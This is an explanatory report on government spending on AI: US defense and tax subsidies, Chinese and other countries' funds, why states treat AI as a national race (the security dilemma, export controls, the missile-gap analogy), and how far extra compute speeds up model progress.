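The armed forces spend more on buying machines than on AI research. Pentagon officials said in June 2025 that their fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. Much of that money is for airframes, engines and sensors, so the figure overstates military spending on AI itself.

The administration asked for far more for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. The $46 billion is slightly more than Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. If Congress approved it, the government would very quickly become a big buyer of AI chips.

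Two smaller figures in the news probably describe parts of the same plan, so they shouldn't be added to the $46 billion. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a request of $29.5 billion for secure data centers and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a separate $4.2 billion budget line that had no funding in earlier years.

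The $46 billion and the drone money are both part of a $350 billion package outside the regular budget. Republicans would have to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. They used it to add about $150 billion for defense in the previous budget cycle. But Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will soon control Congress. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) calls another reconciliation bill unlikely.

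The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Trump has since urged the Senate to pass it immediately. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* reports that Congress hadn't finished the regular defense budget either and faced a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown.

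Senators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their version of the regular budget, giving priority to missile defense, drones and munitions. Their bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, about a ninth of what the administration wanted. The drone program might still get more, because the Pentagon's technology chief has said the Pentagon could give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if Congress rejects the package, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

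Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the drone money as a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for defense with one-time funding, arguing that progress depends on steady yearly increases. The objection applies even more strongly to data centers, because the Pentagon would have to pay for electricity every year and replace the chips after four to six years.

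Military commands may struggle to pay for AI software because they usually buy it from the same accounts that fund training and maintenance, which the war with Iran has drained (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). In June 2026, three weeks after ordering the armed forces to adopt AI faster, the White House asked for $87.6 billion of emergency money but set none aside for AI software. Lackey's company sells this kind of software, an interest he acknowledges.

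AI developers also sell to the military directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 80 times the $200 million maximum.

### What a tax write-off is worth

Tax relief probably matters more to the big companies than all of this. Businesses can deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit, normally over several years. In July 2025 Congress restored a rule that lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the tax saving comes sooner.

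Suppose a profitable company buys $100 billion of chips and pays the federal tax rate of 21%. The table compares its tax savings, in billions of dollars, under the standard depreciation schedule for computers and with an immediate write-off.

| Year | Tax saved on the standard schedule | Tax saved with immediate write-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 21.00 |
| 2 | 6.72 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.42 | 0 |
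| 5 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Total | 21.00 | 21.00 |

In effect, the government lends the company $16.8 billion interest-free in the first year, and the company repays it over the next five years by paying more tax than it otherwise would.

To put a value on the loan, discount each later saving by what the company could earn on the money. At 8% a year, the standard savings are worth $18.4 billion today, so the write-off is worth the remaining $2.6 billion, or 2.6% of the price of the chips. At 15%, the return assumed earlier for AI investments, it is worth $4.3 billion. (The old rules would still have allowed a 20% immediate write-off in 2026, so the change in the law is worth about a fifth less than these figures.)

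Suppose $400 billion of the big four's capital spending in 2026 goes to qualifying equipment. The true figure isn't public, and it excludes most buildings and anything installed abroad. At 8%, the write-off would be worth about $10 billion to them, more than twice the federal AI research budget. They would also have about $67 billion more cash in the first year, which is useful when three of the four are spending more than they earn. And if they buy more equipment every year, each new write-off more than replaces the one before, so the government may wait a long time to get its money back.

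The write-off mainly helps large, profitable companies that own data centers. An AI developer that makes a loss benefits much less, because it has no profit to deduct the cost from and has to save the deduction for later. Developers that rent their computing have no chips of their own to write off.

This write-off could be called an AI subsidy, because AI companies are buying so much equipment that a large part of the benefit goes to them. But any business can use it, including a farmer buying a tractor, and many economists favor it because taxing companies before they have recovered their costs discourages investment.

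Sales-tax exemptions are a clearer case, since many states have written them specifically for data centers. If a state charges 6% and exempts the $100 billion of chips, the company saves $6 billion. It could have deducted that tax from its taxable profit, so the net gain is about $4.7 billion, still well above the $2.6 billion from the write-off. The company never has to repay this money, and it saves again each time it replaces the chips. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the state's exemption saved data center companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, before most of the current boom.

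### Grants, shares, loans and promises

Chip factories get more generous treatment. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes companies that build them in the United States, though not all of these factories make AI chips. It provided $39 billion for grants and created a tax credit of 25%, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The credit is subtracted from a company's tax bill, so a company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying factory saves $3.5 billion.

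In August 2025 the government turned some of these grants into shares, agreeing to take 9.9% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. The deal gave taxpayers a stake that could rise in value, but gave Intel little it hadn't been promised before. Adding the share purchase to the original grants would count the $8.9 billion twice.

The government can also help without giving companies money. The Department of Energy has offered companies land for data centers at four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. If Constellation repays the loan, the cost to taxpayers is only the difference between the interest it pays and what a private lender would have charged for the same risk.

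A government can also promise to be a customer. Britain said in November 2025 that it would buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British start-ups if they met a set standard. The government pays nothing if the chips never meet the standard, but its promise can help a start-up persuade investors that it will have a buyer.

The largest AI spending figure that most people have heard is the $500 billion for Stargate, a plan to spend that amount on data centers over four years. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies and their investors, not the government, are supposed to pay for it.

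### Why estimates for China vary so much

Estimates of Chinese government spending on AI vary widely. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put public spending on AI research at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion in 2018. Bank of America estimated that the government would account for about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of AI capital spending in 2025. Spending surely grew in those seven years, but the first estimate also covers research, while the second covers mostly data centers and equipment.

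China's best-known fund for the industry is its third national chip fund, which started in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The finance ministry, state-owned banks and other state investors have agreed to put in this money over time. The fund buys shares in companies, so it may get the money back. It invests in all kinds of chip-making, not only AI chips.

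In March 2025 China's economic planning agency announced a venture fund that would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) for AI, quantum computing and other technologies. This total is meant to include money from local governments and private investors. Over the fund's planned 20 years, it would average about $7 billion a year, only part of which would be public money for AI.

Public spending on AI can reasonably be counted in several ways, even for a single fund. In an invented example, a city announces an AI fund of 10 billion yuan. The city contributes 1 billion from its own budget, a state-owned bank 3 billion, a state-owned phone company 2 billion and private investors 2 billion. The remaining 2 billion is never raised. By the end of the year, the fund has invested 3 billion in AI companies and 2 billion in a maker of car parts. Public spending on AI could be put at 10 billion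 based on the announcement, 6 billion if the bank and the phone company count as the state, or 1 billion if only the city's budget counts. Only 3 billion, from all investors combined, has reached AI companies.

Funds also invest in other funds. The third chip fund helped set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice.

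Chinese local governments provide further help that national totals don't capture well. Shenzhen offers companies vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan a year toward the cost of training AI models. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. A fair comparison with the United States would count both these discounts and American sales-tax exemptions, or neither. Many comparisons include China's state funds but no American tax relief, which makes the American government look less involved than it is.

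### Other countries

Announcements elsewhere often combine public and private money too. The European Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aims to raise €200 billion, of which companies and investors had offered €150 billion. The other €50 billion is public and includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centers for training AI. Some of the public money comes from existing EU programs.

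Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, but about ¥4 trillion of this is in investments, loan guarantees and similar support that the government may recover. South Korea budgeted about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before. It also plans a 150 trillion won fund for AI and other advanced industries, with half the money coming from private investors. India's cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees over five years, partly to rent AI chips to start-ups and universities at reduced prices.

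The table separates money governments have approved from money they have requested or promised, and from private investment politicians have announced. Dollar figures use exchange rates from around the time of each announcement. An empty cell means only that this section gives no figure of that kind.

| Place | Public money approved | Public money requested or promised | Private money announced by politicians |
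|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.2 billion for AI research, fiscal 2025 | $46 billion for military AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $500 billion for Stargate over four years |
| China | | $47 billion for the third chip fund | |
| European Union | | €50 billion ($52 billion) for InvestAI | €150 billion ($155 billion) for InvestAI |
| France | | | €109 billion ($112 billion) for data centers and other AI projects |
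| Britain | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) over several years | £100 million ($130 million) of chip purchases | £31 billion ($42 billion) from American technology companies |
| Japan | | over ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | |
| South Korea | 10 trillion won ($7 billion), 2026 | 75 trillion won ($54 billion) for AI and other industries over five years | 75 trillion won ($54 billion) for the same fund |
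| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | | |

The right-hand column has the largest sums for the United States, the EU, France and Britain, but these are only announced plans. The £31 billion that the British government announced during Trump's visit in September 2025 is more than 15 times the £2 billion in its own spending plans.

The Gulf states don't fit into the table, because their rulers invest abroad through state-backed funds that behave much like private investors. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a founding investor in Stargate and has bought shares in OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company that builds data centers and develops AI models. The United Arab Emirates promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but the pledge covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, and nobody has published a list of what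 counts toward it.

These funds invest for profit, but also to gain computing power and influence for their countries, and their accounts don't show how much of each investment serves each purpose. Some of their money is in the table's private column. France counts President Emmanuel Macron's €109 billion as private investment, but €30 billion to €50 billion of it is from the United Arab Emirates, for a single group of data centers.

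## Why do governments treat AI as a national race?

Governments give several reasons for supporting AI, but only some are reasons to race. A country that wants more productive factories can adopt AI at its own pace. But a government that fears a rival's army, or expects the first country with far more capable AI to stay ahead permanently, will want to build that AI before its rivals do.

### What governments hope to gain

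The oldest motive is military advantage. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the United States must "aggressively adopt AI" in its armed forces to keep its military preeminence. It also calls for agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to cloud companies' computing in a national emergency. China's government has similar aims. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and uncrewed systems, according to the defense publisher Janes.

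Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI to combat aircraft, because a small fleet of the latest generation can beat a bigger fleet of much older planes. If AI works like that, an army with second-best models would be at a serious disadvantage. But this is only an analogy, and many military uses don't need frontier AI. A drone, for example, can recognize a tank with a fairly small model.

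Governments also expect economic growth from AI. The White House promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. China's cabinet, the State Council, expects AI to be a major source of growth by 2030, according to its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). China would benefit from a new source of growth, since its five-year plan lists weak demand and a changing population among the country's problems (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published in translation by EUCLERA).

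Economic growth alone is a weak reason to race, because a country that adopts AI two years late still gets most of the benefit. It becomes a stronger reason if the leading country can lock in its advantage. The White House assumes it can, writing that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

A third motive is fear of depending on foreign suppliers. A country that buys its chips and cloud services abroad can lose them if the seller's government objects. In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted chip sales to China. Europeans worry about depending on American suppliers. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU relied on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In October 2025, the European Commission's Apply AI strategy encouraged public bodies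 to buy European AI.

The White House wants allies to build on American technology, partly so that they don't come to depend on China. But Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, points out in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that foreign governments already worry about relying on American cloud companies, and that public calls for American "dominance" won't reassure them.

The motive most likely to make governments sprint is the belief that the first state to reach AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would gain a lasting lead. The usual argument is that AGI could do AI research, so the leader's AI would improve faster and faster while its rivals fell further behind. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

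*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a game-theory model to show how strongly this belief can affect a government's choice. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts everyone equally, and a government is sure that its rival will build AGI if it doesn't. The risk is then the same whether or not the government builds AGI, so it can't affect the decision. If the first state gets 100 when AGI works and the second gets nothing, being first is worth 70 more on average than being second. If the second state gets 90 instead, being first is worth only 7 more.

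Tan assumes that the state that comes second gets almost nothing. So far, rivals have usually matched new AI abilities within a year, which is evidence against a lasting lead. This could change if AI took over most AI research.

### The security dilemma

A state can start an arms race without wanting one. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels threatened and responds, and neither ends up safer.

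An AI race between the United States and China might begin when American officials, afraid of falling behind, build data centers and bring AI into the armed forces. Chinese officials can't tell from outside whether a data center serves online shoppers or military planners, because the same chips can do both. They prepare for the worse possibility by building more data centers of their own. American officials then take the Chinese buildup as proof that they were right to worry, and they build more in response.

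Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defense and when the two are hard to tell apart. AI meets the second condition in cybersecurity, since a model that finds a software flaw can help someone fix or exploit it. Whether AI makes attack easier than defense is still uncertain.

A simple version of British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's arms race model shows how the responses add up. Suppose two states would each spend $100 billion without a rival, and each adds 50 cents for every dollar it thinks the other spends. Each state's spending rises from $100 billion to $150 billion, then to $175 billion, and eventually settles at $200 billion. If they add 80 cents per dollar instead, each settles at $500 billion. The increase comes from their reactions to each other, since the amount each would spend without a rival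 hasn't changed.

Each government's official language would give the other reason to react. President Trump's foreword to the Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China's plan warns of "hegemony and power politics" and tells officials to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

However, a security dilemma, strictly speaking, involves states that only want to be safe. A government that seeks dominance does threaten its rival's position, and being more open about its plans wouldn't remove that threat. The American plan combines both aims, because it also treats dominance as a way to stay safe.

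States can also respond by damaging what a rival has built. Clancy and Naugle's model includes attacks on the electricity, water, chips and skilled workers that AI depends on, and they cite Iran's drone attacks on data centers as a recent example. The model is a diagram of likely causes and effects. They haven't yet tested it with numbers, so it can't show how often a race would lead to such attacks.

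### Do chip controls slow China down?

The White House wants to deny its adversaries advanced computing, which it considers essential for economic and military power. Chinese officials have responded to US export controls by putting more effort into making chips at home. The controls may therefore slow China in the short run but strengthen its chip industry in the long run.

There is good evidence that export controls on chips are causing difficulty for Chinese companies now. These companies rent a lot of computing in other countries, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy the best chips. The think tank IFP estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

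Washington is now trying to close this route. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that covers foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get licenses for advanced chips. The rule is meant to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). It took effect on November 19, so by early December it was too soon to see results.

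Even Chinese state media, which would normally play down such problems, admit the controls hurt. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Global Times, November 30), the industry analyst Xiang Ligang expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time. He cites the cost of large training clusters and says China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

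The controls may also be leaking. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the controls have made the best chips harder to get but haven't kept Chinese developers from using them.

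It is plausible that controls spur Chinese investment, but the evidence is weaker. A ban gives Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those sales pay for research. Analysts quoted by Global Times say chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks, and that a halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 could speed up the switch to Chinese chips. SMIC, China's biggest contract chip maker, raised its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure covers chips of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of growth in AI chips.

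China is also trying to get more out of the chips it has. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that the controls pushed Beijing toward this. The five-year plan calls for a national network that would send work to underused data centers. It also encourages companies to use public cloud services, which could spread scarce chips over more users. Schaefer puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

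China would have made some of its chip investment even without the American controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls. Beijing has also pressed its own AI labs to use domestic hardware, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). Both governments are therefore discouraging Chinese labs from buying American chips, and it's hard to say how much of the investment is due to either one.

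In a hypothetical example, China would install 100 units of computing every year without export controls. With controls, it installs only 40 in the first year, but its growing chip industry raises this by 40% a year. It passes 100 units a year in the fourth year, and by the sixth its total exceeds what it would have had without controls. Someone who expects AGI within three years would call these controls a success, while someone who expects decades of industrial competition might call them a mistake. Much of the disagreement about export controls is about how soon the decisive AI will arrive.

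### Is China running the same race?

China's official targets are mostly about using AI. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target as putting AI into 90% of the economy, which would be a far bigger change. The policy counts AI-powered smartphones as smart devices, so China could get much closer to the target through ordinary phone sales.

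A Chinese manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, also calls for extensive use of three to five general-purpose large models in factories and for specialized models for every industrial sector. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is putting broad practical use ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research.

A country can try to win the AI race by having the most AI in its factories rather than the most capable model. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* recounts that China's 2017 AI plan aimed for global leadership by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China's new five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to reach the front in AI and other technologies.

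Some of China's leading companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that it was his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first priority, and later that year he spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence.

The state has said much less. The five-year plan calls on China to "explore" the development of AGI and the building of very large computing clusters, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina collection. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. But the Politburo had used the same Chinese term after a meeting in April 2023, and the term can also mean "general-purpose AI". With either meaning, "explore" is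 milder than "accelerate", which the plan uses repeatedly in its instructions to officials.

China's AI spending is consistent with both views. Alibaba plans to spend far less than its American rivals, and China has announced no Manhattan Project for AGI. But a government without enough chips to lead at the frontier would probably stress practical uses even if it badly wanted AGI. Accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai trained their models on the output of other companies' models also suggest that these companies are following the leaders closely, since such copying can help a developer keep up but is a poor way to get ahead.

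The contrast with the United States is also less sharp than it sounds. The White House blames slow adoption, rather than a lack of good models, for holding back AI's benefits. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also writing for DigiChina, finds that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and use. He thinks they differ most on the role of the state, since Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles while Beijing wants to direct investment.

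Public evidence suggests that China's best developers are racing toward the frontier, with support from a government that mainly asks for useful products. That is different from a state-run sprint to AGI. American officials could misjudge which of these they face, and a similar mistake in the past was expensive.

### The missile gap

In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, American intelligence analysts thought the country could have 500 long-range nuclear missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, photographs from new spy satellites had helped the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the true number was about four.

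The United States was already ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of a gap was only one reason, and politicians found it hard to cancel the missiles once the fear had passed. The Soviet Union also built many more missiles and overtook the United States in number around 1970.

The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce with a full effort, which was much more than they were producing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he didn't have. The highest American estimates came from the Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles.

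When one state overestimates its rival's spending, the rival ends up spending more too. In the earlier example, two states that each added 50 cents for every dollar their rival spent settled at $200 billion each. If one of them overestimates the other's spending by 50%, it settles at $280 billion. The other estimates its rival's spending correctly and responds by increasing its own to $240 billion, which makes the first state's fear look more reasonable than it was.

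China's AI is in some ways easier to check than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can download and test its open models. But military uses are secret, and outsiders can only estimate how many chips Chinese companies have obtained. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American analysts did before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, so the missile gap is a reason to examine the evidence more closely rather than to assume that China is behind.

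The Action Plan proposes regularly comparing how far American and foreign security agencies have adopted AI, and gathering more intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Chilukuri considers this overdue. He says American intelligence agencies study other countries while the Commerce Department studies domestic industry, and the government rarely combines their findings.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

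AI companies have often cited competition with China when asking for policies they had other reasons to want. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones couldn't rely on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits at the time. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. Two years earlier he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government should license powerful models.

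Companies disagree about whether the US should sell AI chips to China. Nvidia has argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while Anthropic has asked for stricter export controls to preserve America's lead. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models, but either company may be sincere and one of them may be right.

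When the Action Plan came out, the White House published praise from business leaders, which the American Presidency Project has archived. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, liked the plan's "mission to win the AI race" and its promise to remove roadblocks. The Hill reported that outside observers generally agreed with the administration about how intense and important the race was.

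It is harder to show that the companies changed policy. Trump had rescinded his predecessor's main AI order on his first day in office, before the companies sent their proposals for the plan. Vice President JD Vance also opposed strict rules for reasons unrelated to China. The Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* reports his warning that they could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off". He also argued that they would favor established companies. Race arguments don't always succeed, either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, despite claims that state laws would help China.

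Lighter rules may not help a country win, either. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina collection that China often uses law to bring technology to market. Its regulators approved test zones for driverless taxis and wrote rules on insurance and liability. Driverless taxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones, although American companies began testing years earlier. But Zhang notes that sudden regulatory crackdowns in China have frightened investors.

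### Countries that only want their own AI

Most governments have no realistic chance of leading in frontier AI, and many aren't trying to. They want enough AI at home that a foreign government or company can't cut them off. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring this "AI sovereignty" as the share of a country's AI computing power that it controls itself. A country that controls all 10 of its units of computing power would score 100%, while one that controls 80 of its 200 units would score only 40% but could do far more with AI.

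Europe's plans mostly aim at this kind of capacity. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Each of its planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, enough to train large models. This would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies but not on foreign chip makers, because most of the chips would probably be American.

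The Gulf states have a different aim, which is to replace their income from oil. Saudi Arabia's 2020 AI strategy set a goal of ranking among the top 15 countries by 2030, which suggests that it did not expect to win the race. The United Arab Emirates wants to be a world leader by 2031. But the huge data center campus it announced with the United States in May 2025 relies on American chips, which can be exported only if the US government grants a license.

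This spending doesn't necessarily speed up frontier AI development. A government that buys chips for its hospitals and universities helps people use existing AI, and during a shortage it may leave fewer chips for frontier developers. In the long run, though, its orders help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Gulf funds' investments abroad have a more direct effect, because when Abu Dhabi's MGX buys shares in OpenAI, the money can go straight into research on the next model.

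## How much does more money speed up AI progress?

More money speeds up AI progress, but less than you might expect from the amounts spent. By a rough calculation, a developer that doubles the compute it uses for its models reaches a given level of ability about three months earlier. Much of the spending doesn't go into new models, and each doubling costs twice as much as the last.

### From dollars to a better model

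Spending can take years to produce a better model. A company first needs a building, a power connection and chips, and Meta's partners in Louisiana and Texas won't have their data centers ready until 2028 and 2029. Developing the model then takes most of a year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from around May to around September 2024, and the model came out in February 2025. On a similar timetable, most of the big four's capital spending in 2026 will affect models released in 2027 or later.

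Only some of the new chips go to frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. Its electricity use grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users.

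If OpenAI used half of its 10 to 15% share of the world's AI compute for research, and a tenth of that half for final training runs, as in 2024, those runs took 0.5 to 0.75% of the world's total.

Training compute also has diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell by about 3.4% each time compute doubled. Going from $1 billion of compute to $2 billion would therefore cut this error by the same percentage as going from $50 billion to $100 billion.

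Prediction error is a poor measure of what a model can do for its users, so researchers also give models practical tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 sets of these tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the rate of about 15 it found in an earlier analysis. The index covers only abilities that have been tested, and a ten-point gain may not mean the same practical improvement everywhere on the scale.

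The table compares five developers' compute with their best released models. Compute is measured in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 | Best index score by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 155.2 |
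| xAI | 0.62 million | 156.2 |

A developer's budget is a poor guide to how good its models are. OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as xAI, but its best model was only about five months ahead of xAI's at the recent rate of progress. Anthropic had the highest score with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, level with Google's best. These comparisons are rough, because most scores have a margin of error of about three points and Google DeepMind's compute could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

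### More compute or better methods?

Developers also find better methods, which let them train an equally good model with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the yearly multiple was about four.

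The compute used to train frontier models grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI. A rate of 4.5 times a year equals about 2.2 doublings. Better methods have the same effect as additional doublings. Dividing 12 months by the combined number of doublings per year gives the time that one extra doubling of compute saves.

| Better methods halve the compute needed every | Equivalent growth in compute per year | Share of progress from compute | Time saved by doubling compute |
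|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 72% | 4.0 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 59% | 3.3 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 47% | 2.6 months |

This calculation treats compute and methods as separate, but developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 150 on the index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. Someone who looked only at the training runs would credit better methods, but OpenAI may have found those methods by spending more on experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If all algorithmic progress depended on compute in this way, doubling compute would be equivalent to about 5.5 months of progress.

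A good method can also be very cheap to apply once someone has found it. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI assumes that turning an existing model, probably GPT-4o, into the reasoning model o1 took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the original. The score rose from 129 to 143, about as much as the frontier now gains in a year. (Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, so some of the cost moved from training to inference.)

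Models without reasoning had been improving by only 6 points a year. Progress then sped up even though growth in compute was slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This shows that a new idea can matter more than a year of extra spending, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because OpenAI's own compute grew faster than the worldwide figure.

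Some ideas may work well only for developers that already have a lot of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past gain from better algorithms came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, above all the transformer, the design behind most current language models. If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress depended on developers having the money to build bigger models.

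### What money can't buy quickly

Electricity is the most obvious limit. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, after tripling its use in each of the previous two years. Three more years at that rate would take it to 51 gigawatts, or about a tenth of average American electricity use. Data center owners can build their own gas plants, but in 2025 the makers of large turbines already had several years of orders to fill.

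AI chips also need special high-speed memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

Skilled researchers are scarce too. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An offer like that can move a researcher to Meta within weeks, but it doesn't increase the number of experienced researchers in the world.

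While chips and staff are in short supply, a developer can get more of them by paying more, but this leaves fewer for others. Its next model may arrive sooner and a rival's later, so the industry may hardly speed up overall. Over several years, higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, so the extra money does more to speed up total progress.

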